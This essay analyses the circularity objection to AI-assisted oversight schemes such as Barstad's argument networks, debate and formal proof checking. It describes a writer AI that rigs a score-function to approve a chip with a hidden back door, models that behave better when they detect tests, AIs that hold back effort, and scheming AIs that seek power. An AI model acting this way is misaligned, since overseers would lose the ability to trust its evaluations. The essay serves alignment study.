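# The circularity objection to recursive oversight: if an AI can be trusted to write the evaluator, why not ask it for the answer?

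## The proposal that drew the objection

Recursive oversight is an approach to AI alignment that uses AI help, stage by stage, to supervise AI work that people could not judge unaided. People usually supervise an AI by reading and marking its answers, but this stops working once an answer is too long or too hard for them. Some proposals therefore have an AI write the evaluator, which is any procedure that scores an answer or an argument for it. The circularity objection is that an AI trustworthy enough to write the evaluator could simply answer the question.

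In March 2023, Tor Økland Barstad, who writes about alignment online, summarised a scheme of his own in *Tor Økland Barstad's Shortform*, acknowledged that it would seem circular to many readers, and replied to that objection in a few lines. He took the summary from *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, a longer draft that he had abandoned half-finished. The draft contains most of the details of how the scheme works.

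### How training follows the score

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with arithmetic that turns an input into an output. To train it is to change the weights. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from a score for the model's output and works out, for every weight, how much the score would change if that weight went up by a tiny amount. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this a great many times. In symbols, with S for the score and η for a small step size, each weight w becomes w + η × (∂S/∂w). (The word "descent" comes from the convention of reducing an error; raising a score is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

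Suppose an invented model has a single weight w and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. The weight starts at 0, where the score is −9 and its slope is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and raises the score to −5.76. The second step moves it to 1.08, and after fifty steps it is within 0.0001 of 3. If the person who wrote the formula had meant 4 but typed 3 by mistake, the weight would still have settled at 3.

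When people mark text, no such formula links the weights to the score, so trainers have the model produce several answers to a question, collect marks for them, and adjust the weights to make answers like the well-marked ones more likely. Because human time is expensive, a second model trained to imitate the markers often does most of the marking. As with the mistyped 3, training rewards whatever earns the mark, whether or not the markers meant to reward it.

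Now imagine two models, one that gives the true answer and one that gives the answer the marker will most readily accept. They behave alike and earn the same marks on questions where the marker can tell true from false. On other questions, the second model does at least as well, and it does better whenever the truth is surprising or hard to explain. Gradient descent on marks alone therefore never favours the first model, and it favours the second on the hardest questions.

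Human marking is therefore reliable only for work that people can check. A person can run a ten-line program and see what it does, but nobody can do the equivalent for a very long proof. According to the draft, evaluating a whole proof might take anywhere from days to years, and sometimes more than a lifetime. Adding markers would average out random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. People misjudge the same kinds of argument in the same ways, and a model under training can learn to produce those kinds of argument.

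### Recursive oversight and its neighbours

The natural response is to have an AI help the marker. If people can reliably supervise a weak AI, it might help them supervise a somewhat stronger one, which might in turn help with the next.

Researchers disagree about what the term recursive oversight covers. On a narrow reading, it covers only methods that use weak oversight to build stronger oversight, with splitting up tasks as a central example. This excludes debate, in which AIs of similar strength check one another. A broader reading includes any AI help with supervision, even from equals. The distinction matters because one can doubt that a series of weak overseers could supervise arbitrarily powerful systems and still think some form of debate might. The broad reading is more useful for discussing the circularity objection, because the objection applies whenever people rely on an AI to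 help judge an AI, however strong the helper is.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each gets a reward if the judge picks its answer. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still pick the honest side.

Factored cognition breaks a hard intellectual task into many small, mostly independent pieces, each of which someone can do with little knowledge of the rest. Whether enough hard tasks can be divided this way is an open question.

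Barstad borrowed from both, as the title of his draft indicates. He took the idea of splitting up work from factored cognition, but applied it to evaluating an argument that an AI has already produced. He described the result as similar to debate, but with more machinery, higher computational demands and more robust ways of deciding which human judgements to rely on.

### The scheme, part by part

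The draft starts from a plan that Barstad himself calls a bad idea. People ask a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, for mathematical proofs, and mathematicians check them. This lets the system communicate directly with human readers, and nobody knows how well it could manipulate them. The mathematicians might also approve a proof that is incorrect.

He then repairs the plan one modification at a time. First, a separate system predicts what the mathematicians would say, so that no one has to read the proof. Next, the proof is divided into steps, each small enough to judge in one sitting, preferably in about 3 to 30 minutes. Predictions about single steps are easier to test than predictions about whole proofs, and they make it possible to predict the verdict on a proof too long to read in a lifetime. Later modifications raise the standard by asking reviewers how confident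 they are, giving some reviewers more weight than others and restricting the form that a step may take. The tenth, which is the one that invites the charge of circularity, has AIs help design the scoring itself. At that point the draft turns into bracketed notes, some in Norwegian. Barstad covers the same material only in short summaries further down and in the Shortform thread.

The scheme that emerges has three sets of AIs, with people standing above them.

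The first set, the builders, writes argument networks. These are arguments split into small linked steps, each of which a reviewer can judge on its own. A step is either an assumption or a conclusion drawn from earlier steps, and later steps can use that conclusion as an assumption. The builders should state what each step assumes and define its terms. People may also require every step to fit one of a few templates. A very simple template would allow only arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B".

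Barstad's proposal extends beyond mathematics. He treats a proof as an unusually rigorous argument, and a network might also be used to argue that a program matches its description or that an AI's output matches what people requested. Such requests contain vague words, which he compares to wood, acceptable inside a skyscraper but unsuitable for building all of it. He would use precise terms for nearly all of the reasoning, with perhaps a single step connecting the precise result to the vague request.

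The builder can justify its answer with different reasoning from the reasoning it used to reach it, and could search for the argument people find easiest to follow. The Pythagorean theorem, for example, has hundreds of known proofs. The builder could also argue indirectly, by writing a program and showing why the program's output settles the question. Few people can calculate 535.445 to the power of 432 in their heads, but people can build a machine that does and have good reason to trust it. Much of Barstad's optimism about the range of questions that networks could handle rests on this indirect approach.

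The builder is trying to get a high score throughout, and so has an incentive to include any misleading step that would raise it.

A second set of AIs, the predictors, makes assessment predictions, which are forecasts of how a given person would judge a step or answer a question about it. Some questions are about substance, such as whether the step seems valid and how sure the person is. Others are about presentation, such as whether one definition is more ambiguous than another, or whether the step breaks a rule the reviewer has just read. The predictors may be uncertain, and they may make no forecast on some questions, but Barstad requires that they be neither overconfident nor biased.

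Prediction makes very long arguments practical in this design, since a network might contain far more steps than any group of people could read. It also means people don't have to read the text, which matters if the system that wrote it might be trying to manipulate its readers.

A third set of AIs, the **writers**, writes score-functions. A score-function is an evaluator in the form of a short program that scores argument networks. It gets forecasts of human judgements from the predictors and sets how much weight to give them. It might give a score of zero to any network containing a step that breaks a rule, or discount the opinions of people who are easily misled on the topic. It can also take the network's shape into account, since a long chain has many places where an error could occur, while a conclusion supported by several separate routes can still hold if one fails.

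The draft offers only a tentative model for the overall score. It treats every step as a pillar with some chance of crumbling, and considers how often the conclusion would still stand. This is hard to work out when the steps depend on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that two routes lead to a conclusion and each has a 0.9 chance of being sound. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, so the conclusion has a 0.99 chance of keeping some support. If both routes rely on the same doubtful assumption, and that assumption is the only thing that can go wrong, the second route adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.9. A score-function has to distinguish these cases, but Barstad says only that it would need to account for the dependence "somehow".

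He wants the writers to find a way to pick out good human judgement, meaning judgement made under conditions in which people reliably get that kind of step right. He thinks the worry that "a superintelligence could fool people" is too coarse because it doesn't specify which people, on what subject, or under what restrictions on the argument. A system that knows how to fool people would also know when they are hard to fool, even for another such system. He compares this to magicians setting rules for other magicians, such as a ban on cards. The writer's task is to put its knowledge of when people are hard to fool into a program.

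So far, a writer has no reason to write a score-function honestly, so the score-functions are themselves scored under rules that people set. Barstad calls this a score-function for score-functions, and he allows for more levels. In one of his illustrations, people define a fourth-level score-function that judges third-level requirements, which in turn judge second-level ones. The second-level requirements judge those at the first level, and only these judge the functions that produce the desired output. The rules penalise a score-function that lets arguments for contradictory conclusions score highly. They also limit what a score-function may contain, so that a writer has little room to favour its own conclusions. If the rules work, even a writer that cares only about its own score will do best by picking out good human judgement.

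With all this in place, people could ask an AI for a piece of work and require an argument network to show that the work is what they asked for. They would trust the work if the network scored highly. The last item in Barstad's summary is to request work that helps build robustly aligned AI systems. The scheme becomes recursive here, because people use whatever they have verified at one stage as a tool for the next.

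### What the scheme takes for granted

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* lists four prerequisites, and none of them is small.

The first is AI of roughly human level or above. Barstad wrote that he did not think the technique would work with any system available in early 2023, "at least not very well/extensively". He never proposed it as a way to supervise the chatbots of the time, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it could have supervised them.

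The second is containment. The AIs must already be isolated, and Barstad would rather this happen too early than too late. He calls any risky interaction with them "touching the lava", and he mainly means two kinds. One is showing people text that the AI has written. The other is running programs that the AI has written, or programs that evaluate its output, on computers that are not isolated. By isolated he means having no internet access, using no memory sticks that are also used elsewhere, and perhaps having electromagnetic shielding.

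The third prerequisite is usable assessment predictions, which may be narrow or imprecise but need some minimum of accuracy. This is in tension with the second prerequisite. The straightforward way to test a predictor's accuracy is to show people the steps and compare their answers with the forecast, but if an AI wrote the steps, that is a way of touching the lava. Barstad calls this "a bit of a conundrum" and says he has thought about it a great deal. The draft has a heading for an addendum on the subject with almost nothing under it, though the Shortform thread sets out some of the ideas.

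Fourth, the AIs must try to get the highest score they can on every individual request. The scheme's safety depends partly on asking AIs to find faults in a score-function, and if an AI sometimes holds back, its failure to find a fault is only weak evidence that there are none. Barstad says that such systems would be trivial to obtain with unlimited powers of gradient descent, but that he does not know how hard it would be in the real world and against a deadline.

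A fifth assumption is missing from the list, though the draft touches on it elsewhere. It must be possible to break the arguments that matter into steps that people can judge. Barstad admits that a step may look small and still refer to very complex ideas, and that whether anyone can explain it clearly, even to smart people, depends on the case. Searching for easier routes helps only where one exists.

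He thought that techniques of this kind had a good chance of solving the alignment problem in theory, "but not necessarily in practice", where time and computing power are limited and containment depends partly on how organisations behave. He also thought they could serve as a second layer of assurance for people who believe they have already built an aligned system but might be wrong.

### A worked example

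This invented example is far smaller than anything the scheme is meant for. A program F takes a whole number x and returns x\*x + 1. The claim is that F never returns a negative number. A builder produces an argument network with four steps, and a predictor forecasts what share of competent reviewers would agree with each step.

| Step | Content | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For any input x, F returns x\*x + 1. | 0.99 |
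| 2 | x\*x is never negative. | 0.98 |
| 3 | Adding 1 to a number that is not negative gives a number that is not negative. | 0.99 |
| 4 | From steps 1, 2 and 3 it follows that F never returns a negative number. | 0.99 |

The writer has supplied a simple score-function, which gives a network the score of its weakest step. The lowest of the four values is 0.98, so the network scores 0.98 and the argument passes, since the pass mark is 0.95.

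## The circularity objection, premise by premise

The network about F passed because the score-function used only the weakest step, a rule the writer chose. Under another rule, the same network might have failed or a bad one might have passed, so people need a reason to accept the writer's rule. If their reason is that they trust the writer, they could have asked it about F directly.

Barstad expected this objection. In his notes for the unfinished tenth modification in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, he wrote that AI help with the scoring "may look as a step back". He left a gap there for a quotation of what some readers might think, but never filled it in. His short reply of March 2023 appeals to what people can safely score during gradient descent and to the search for contradictory conclusions. The numbered premises below and the distinctions between kinds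 of trust are reconstructions.

### The argument

1. The scheme needs evaluators, written by AI, that pick out good human judgements.
2. People can rely on such an evaluator only if they trust the AI that wrote it.
3. If people can trust an AI to write the evaluator, they can trust it to answer the question directly.

If people don't have a writer they can trust, then by premises 1 and 2 they have no evaluator they can rely on, so they can't use the scheme. If they do have one, they don't need the scheme, because by premise 3 they can ask the writer for the answer and skip the builders, the predictors and the score-functions.

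Barstad accepts premise 1. Commenting on johnswentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he wrote that people may be unable to write a score-function that would force good output, though they may be able to outline one. His published proposal, *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, leaves writing the score-function to competing AIs. If people could write good evaluators unaided, they would not need to trust an AI to do it, and the objection would not apply. The dispute is therefore about premises 2 and 3.

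### What "trust" means

People might trust an AI's aims, believing it is trying to do what they asked, or they might trust its ability. They might also trust a single program it wrote because that program passed a check, much as a patient with no opinion of her doctor might trust a blood test because a second laboratory got the same result. This last kind of trust doesn't extend to the next thing the AI writes.

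In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a related distinction between output-focused evaluation, which examines the thing produced, and process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents or look into the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Trusting an AI's aims or ability relies on process-focused evaluation, while trusting a program because it has been checked relies on output-focused evaluation.

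The premises look different depending on which kind of trust they refer to.

| Object of trust | Premise 2: relying on an evaluator requires trusting its writer | Premise 3: trust for writing carries over to answering |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's aims | Doubtful, if a good check can make up for bad aims | Plausible for honesty, but silent on skill |
| The writer's ability | Doubtful, if a check would expose a badly written evaluator | Depends on whether judging answers takes the skill of finding them |
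| One output that passed a check | True almost by definition | False, because checking a program doesn't check a separate answer |

The argument works only if "trust" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means trust in aims and ability, Barstad can deny premise 2, since his scheme is meant to get usable evaluators from writers whose aims nobody can vouch for. If it means trust in a checked output, he can deny premise 3. Readers can easily accept both premises by switching from one row's meaning of "trust" to the other's. Premise 2 seems obvious because nobody should rely on a program that no one has checked, and premise 3 seems obvious because an honest and able AI would answer honestly and ably.

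The objector can still ask how people would check the score-function. It may be short enough to read, but nobody can confirm the score it gives to a network of a million steps about a question that no person can answer. People can check it only on easier cases. To rely on it for the hard ones, they must assume that it works the same way there, and the natural reason to assume so is that the writer meant it to. This reinstates premise 2 for exactly the questions that people wanted help with. A satisfactory reply must give another reason to expect good behaviour on the hard cases.

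Another reply to premise 2 is that delegation may not need proof of good aims. Scientists rely on results they have never repeated, partly because colleagues can challenge a procedure and hold someone responsible for it. Similarly, people might let an AI write evaluators once it behaves predictably in unusual cases and they can find and correct its mistakes. This is a more reasonable standard than complete knowledge of a model's internals. But it does little to answer the objection, because the dispute is about whether people can find an evaluator's mistakes. If a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better then, tests would miss the mistakes people need to find.

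### Competence and honesty

Premise 3 combines a claim about competence with a claim about honesty. The first is that an AI able to write a good evaluator can also answer the questions the evaluator covers. The second is that an AI that would write the evaluator honestly would also answer those questions honestly.

The competence claim is far from obvious. Someone can write a proof checker, a program that verifies each line of a proof, without being able to find the proofs it will check. If evaluators in general are like that, a weak AI that people already trust could write an evaluator for the work of a much stronger one. People would need that evaluator because the weak AI's own answers would be worthless.

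Barstad's scheme doesn't depend on such a gap, however, because nothing in it makes the writers weaker than the builders. Even if the writers are able to answer, Barstad would still say that people have no good reason to believe them. The honesty claim therefore matters more for his version of the scheme.

That claim is plausible if the AI is honest because of its aims, since aims should carry over from one task to another. But suppose the AI cares only about its score. If people set rules under which the most accurate evaluator always scores highest, it will write an accurate evaluator. If they then ask it an open question and score the answer by how convincing they find it, it will write a convincing answer. Its aims are the same in both tasks, but only the first gives it a reason to be accurate, so its accuracy there is no reason to trust its answer to the open question.

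So the honesty claim can fail, but only if people can set rules for evaluators that reward accuracy more reliably than their marking of answers does. If those rules are as easy to exploit as their marking, adding an evaluator doesn't help.

### Two ways of asking directly

"Why not just ask?" can mean two things. People might ask the writer the question and read its answer, with no evaluator in between. This is a direct answer in the strict sense, and it is what premise 3 refers to. Or they might keep the evaluator and search for the answer it rates highest, without asking for a long supporting argument.

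This kind of search is much riskier than using the same evaluator to compare a few answers. For example, an evaluator might score 1,000 candidate answers, only one of which is correct. The correct answer gets 0.97, 998 wrong answers score below 0.5, and the remaining wrong answer gets 0.99 because it contains a trick that the evaluator misses. The evaluator scores the correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 99.9% of the time, but a search for the highest score always returns the wrong answer that got 0.99.

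A longer search is more likely to hit one of the evaluator's rare mistakes. Barstad's scheme carries the same risk, because its builders also search for high scores. He hopes to reduce that risk by requiring arguments in small steps and by having other AIs look for high-scoring arguments on both sides. Searching over answers without arguments gives up these safeguards and still requires a trustworthy evaluator, so it can't make the scheme unnecessary.

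### Who evaluates the evaluator?

People often confuse the circularity objection with a worry about regress. If an evaluator needs another evaluator to approve it, the second seems to need a third, and so on. Barstad answers that people write the rules at the top. This would end the regress if they can judge those rules well, but it wouldn't refute premise 3. An objector could accept the whole hierarchy and still say that any AI fit to work inside it is fit to answer the question.

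In the comments on johnswentworth's essay, DirectedEvolution suggested that people who can't yet verify that an AI is aligned may still be able to verify proposed methods of verification. johnswentworth compared this to a client who can't judge a drawing, refuses to learn about lines and colour, and hires someone to write a verification plan for her to verify. He thought she should try drawing herself. DirectedEvolution replied that the client already has a better test, because she can look at the drawing and ask for changes, and that alignment has no equivalent.

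Both are partly right, because a higher level helps only if people find it easier to judge than the one below. For example, the rule "no evaluator may pass arguments for contradictory conclusions" is easier to assess than a million-step argument. But a higher level isn't automatically easier to judge, and a client who understands neither drawings nor verification plans gains nothing from reviewing the plan instead of the drawings.

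### Does a second system only move the problem?

A milder complaint is that schemes with two parts only move the problem. Paul Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* collects several of his alignment proposals. One of them, Oversight Leagues, trains an agent and an evaluator against each other and gives the evaluator extra training to keep it ahead. A reader asked whether this only replaced the problem of aligning one system with the problem of aligning one system made of two parts.

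Bricman replied that the problem has two parts. People have to align the agent with the evaluator, which he thought they knew how to do because the evaluator runs on a computer. They also have to align the evaluator with what people want, using a fixed set of good examples and a growing set of increasingly subtle bad ones supplied by the agent. He admitted that he wasn't sure this would make the evaluator match human preferences accurately.

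If aligning the evaluator were easier than aligning the agent from scratch, that would answer the complaint. It would not by itself answer the circularity objection, which is that people who have an AI they can trust to build the evaluator don't need the evaluator, because they can ask that AI for the answer instead. This objection applies however hard the evaluator is to build.

### The client who cannot judge the work

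johnswentworth's essay is about the person who asks. It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries and fails to explain that nobody can draw them. johnswentworth thinks this is the normal result when people hand over thinking they couldn't have done themselves. The expert may hide the faults in the work, or guess wrongly what the client wants, or each may wrongly believe that the other has understood. The client often doesn't notice that anything went wrong, so she can't improve by trial and error.

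One of johnswentworth's examples shows why good aims aren't enough. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find no plan to deceive anyone. The model is predicting what text usually follows such a question. The researchers' boss concludes that they can trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the action is good. johnswentworth expects real failures to be subtler, and he recommends that anyone hoping to hand alignment research to an AI first learn more about alignment.

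Jonathan Paulson replied that this "proves way too much". He argued that most white-collar work is thinking done for someone else, and that it succeeds because people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it themselves. johnswentworth answered that in most such cases the buyer could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying a standard product. Paulson pointed out that Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone alone and that Boeing's chief executive couldn't design a plane. johnswentworth then narrowed the question to whether the person in charge could have done each non-standard piece. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could have and Cook could not, and that Boeing's planes are probably much worse than they could be.

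johnswentworth also mentioned his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. Simon Fischer, another commenter, replied that nobody needs to code to see that software is slow and buggy. johnswentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found a competent developer. Fischer thought this was a practical difficulty that couldn't support the general claim. He was right, because people can judge a good deal of work that they couldn't do. The claim still holds for work whose faults don't show in ordinary use. A score-function that favours a few false conclusions, unlike a bad app, might look fine for years.

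Steven Byrnes, also commenting on the essay, argued that if people can't recognise a good solution to alignment, they will fail with or without AI help. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks avoiding AI solves the problem. However, Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and may lack such evidence for an AI. They can therefore check a colleague's work less strictly than an AI's.

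This argument supports premise 2 of the circularity objection, because a buyer who can't judge the product has to rely on the seller. But it weakens premise 3, because the client in the sketch has an honest expert to ask and still can't get what she needs. If johnswentworth is right, people might also misunderstand a trustworthy AI's answer, so a clear argument in small steps could be useful.

### Which work people can check

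The strength of premise 2 depends on how well people can evaluate a given kind of work. Carlsmith sorts research roughly into three kinds. Some has a single number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments, predictions and mathematics help settle disagreements. He calls the rest conceptual, and people have little beyond thinking and arguing to evaluate it with. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism.

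He groups much of alignment research with ordinary science and expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes describing threats nobody has yet observed and assessing approaches nobody can yet test. He also questions how much AI can help people check research. A huge team of average online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new string theory, even if they could split the job into small tasks and listen to AIs debate it.

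Writing a score-function involves more than one kind of work. Some of it is empirical, since people can run a search to see whether AIs can find two high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions. It seems a more conceptual question whether a score-function that survives this search tracks good human judgement on questions humans can't check. On Carlsmith's account, people should be much more confident about the empirical question than the conceptual one.

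Carlsmith's own plan faces a version of the circularity problem. He wants to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), his term for AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If building one took a lot of AI help with conceptual research, then "on pain of circularity" that help would have to come from some other system. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't take that much. He plans to automate experimental research first, while people can still check it, and to use the results to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work.

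This gives people a reason not to ask immediately for the answer they want most. They might rely on an AI for experiments because they can check the results, but have no grounds to believe its overall plan for making a superintelligence safe. The objection leaves out this position because it treats trust as all or nothing. Recursive oversight still has a weak point where people move from work they can check to work they can't.

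Carlsmith even considers using scheming AIs, meaning ones that secretly seek power, for research. He calls this very dangerous and would first look for another plan. It would require strong checks on the output, ways to stop the AIs from holding back their best work, and barriers against escape and manipulation. He thinks it is more promising for experimental than for conceptual research, and he would do it only until there was enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to premise 2 for the kinds of output that people can check robustly.

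### Where the objection succeeds

The objection succeeds if the AI writing the evaluator can submit any score-function it likes. Barstad acknowledges this in his comments on johnswentworth's essay, where he wrote that "the AI could simply have the score-function be itself" and approve only the conclusions it liked.

Suppose people want to know whether a chip design contains a hidden back door. It does, but the writer wants them to build the chip anyway. One builder argues that the design is safe and another that it isn't. The writer's score-function ignores the steps and the predicted human judgements and scores only the conclusion, giving 1 to "safe" and 0 to "not safe". On questions whose answers people already know, it gives 1 to the true conclusion.

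All three premises hold for this score-function. It would pass the obvious tests, because it is right whenever people can check it and never gives a high score to two contradictory conclusions, since the writer never approves both. Its score for the chip is just the writer's opinion expressed as a number. People could rely on that score only if they trusted the writer's aims, and if they did, they could ask the writer directly.

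This is why Barstad wants people to restrict what a writer can submit. Banning copies of the writer would not be enough, because a writer that cares about only a few questions could put its preferred answers in a short list and score everything else honestly.

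## Whether judging answers well means being able to give them

A writer can hide its preferred conclusions in an evaluator only if it has some. But someone can write a good evaluator without knowing the answer to any of the questions it will be used on. The competence half of premise 3 is true only if this is impossible, or at least too rare to matter.

### Finding and checking

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors from 8051 alone takes a search. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, and 22 primes fail before 83 works. (Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² gets 83 and 97 immediately, so the length of a search depends on the methods the searcher knows.) If two primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable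 time.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to answer questions, makes the difference precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check. For example, the number 83 proves that the answer to "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes.

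Most researchers believe that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture about how slow the search must be for one problem in NP. OpenAI announced a disproof of it in October 2026 and released its model's output for experts to study, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof holds, some searches are faster than people had assumed, but finding an answer could still be harder than checking one.

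For a problem in NP, a short proof is guaranteed to exist only when the answer is "yes". Someone can prove that a chip contains a back door by pointing to it, but there may be no short proof that it doesn't. This is a problem for oversight, because people who ask whether a design has a hidden fault usually hope to rely on a "no".

### A judge weaker than both players

Debate offers a way to handle such questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worked out what it could do in theory by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. If H answers questions unaided, it can settle those in P. If an AI supplies a proof x and H only checks it, they can settle those in NP. Now add a second AI, which tries to refute the first with a reply y. The first AI wins if it can find an x that H accepts whatever y the second AI chooses:

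∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The claim that a chip has no back door can now be tested, because the second AI will point to any back door it can find.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best available move.

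A small version of one of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows how little the judge has to do. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure, which is false. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob picks the second pair. Alice has to say that 15 is prime, and she loses when the judge divides it by 3.

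If Alice had said six and split it honestly each time, every figure would have been true and Bob would have had no false one to exploit. For about a million numbers, the argument takes 20 halvings, but the judge still only adds small numbers and tests one number at the end, without needing to be able to count the primes.

An objector can correctly reply that Bob is part of the evaluation and could have done the counting. This narrows what the theorem shows. The judge can be far weaker than the AIs it judges, but it needs a critic strong enough to find the false half every time. Suppose Bob picks the false half with probability 0.95 in each of 20 rounds, and Alice tells the truth from then on whenever he misses. He exposes a false total only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

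Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. They also say that people must test in each setting whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their small experiment, two debaters chose the few pixels that a judge saw before classifying a handwritten digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A judge can therefore gain a lot from debaters who see more than it does, at least when they can't fake the pixels they reveal.

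Two later papers relax some of the assumptions, but neither makes a real critic reliable. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power, so a lie could win because it takes too much computation to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with a fixed amount of computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so making a question a thousand times longer adds roughly the same number of queries whatever its original length.

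### A checker that has no answers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small part of the software does the final check without help from a critic, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. If someone gives this checker a conjecture with no proof, it cannot determine whether the conjecture is true. It is a trusted evaluator that cannot produce answers, so judging answers well does not always require being able to give them.

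Lean also lets people use the work of an AI they don't trust. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of its model Astra had found. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the problems had been open for at least a decade and that the arguments took up 249 pages. Having the same AI find the arguments and write the formal proofs isn't circular, because a formal proof with a false step would fail Lean's check whoever had written it.

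OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, had much less of this protection. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

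OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit.

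The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence that formal checking works. The manuscripts shared a single error, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so the error could easily have fallen in that group by chance. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean would have rejected a wrong sign that broke the argument.

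For the rest, people have to read the proofs. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland's estimate would have seemed generous not long before. In April 2025, in a discussion on Lean's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called language models' answers to recent competition problems "abysmal" and argued that further progress required a trusted verifier like Lean (Buzzard, 2025). By October 2026, a model could produce many apparently correct proofs without formalising them all. thezvi notes that the model puts a lot of effort into verification in its recorded reasoning. This gives the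 objection some support, because a model this good at checking its own proofs is also very good at finding them, and nobody has shown that it could have one ability without the other.

Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

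The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is more serious. OpenAI said in October that it had proved a version of the theory exists, and the Lean code came out later. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. If the post is right, the announcement would be misleading even if all the code passes Lean's check.

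Comparing a formal statement with a question is much less work than reading the 1,147-page proof in the Yang–Mills case. It resembles the single step in Barstad's scheme that connects a precise result to a vague request. But most safety questions that people would want an AI to answer have no agreed formal statement. A score-function for ordinary arguments, unlike Lean, has to predict when readers will make mistakes, and no fixed set of rules exists for that. Writing such a function may take much more of the skill needed to answer the questions than writing a proof checker does.

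### What happens when people search with an evaluator

People can use Lean to produce answers by brute force. They could generate every possible text in order of length, run each one through the checker, and keep the first that proves or disproves the conjecture. If either proof exists, they will eventually find it. An evaluator combined with a search can therefore produce answers, which is the second way of asking directly described in the last section. Blind search would take far too long for most interesting questions, but a language model makes much better guesses.

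This supports part of the competence claim. With enough computing power, an AI that can write a good evaluator can also produce answers that the evaluator approves. Whether people should believe those answers depends on how often the evaluator approves wrong ones. A correct proof checker never does, but any other evaluator may.

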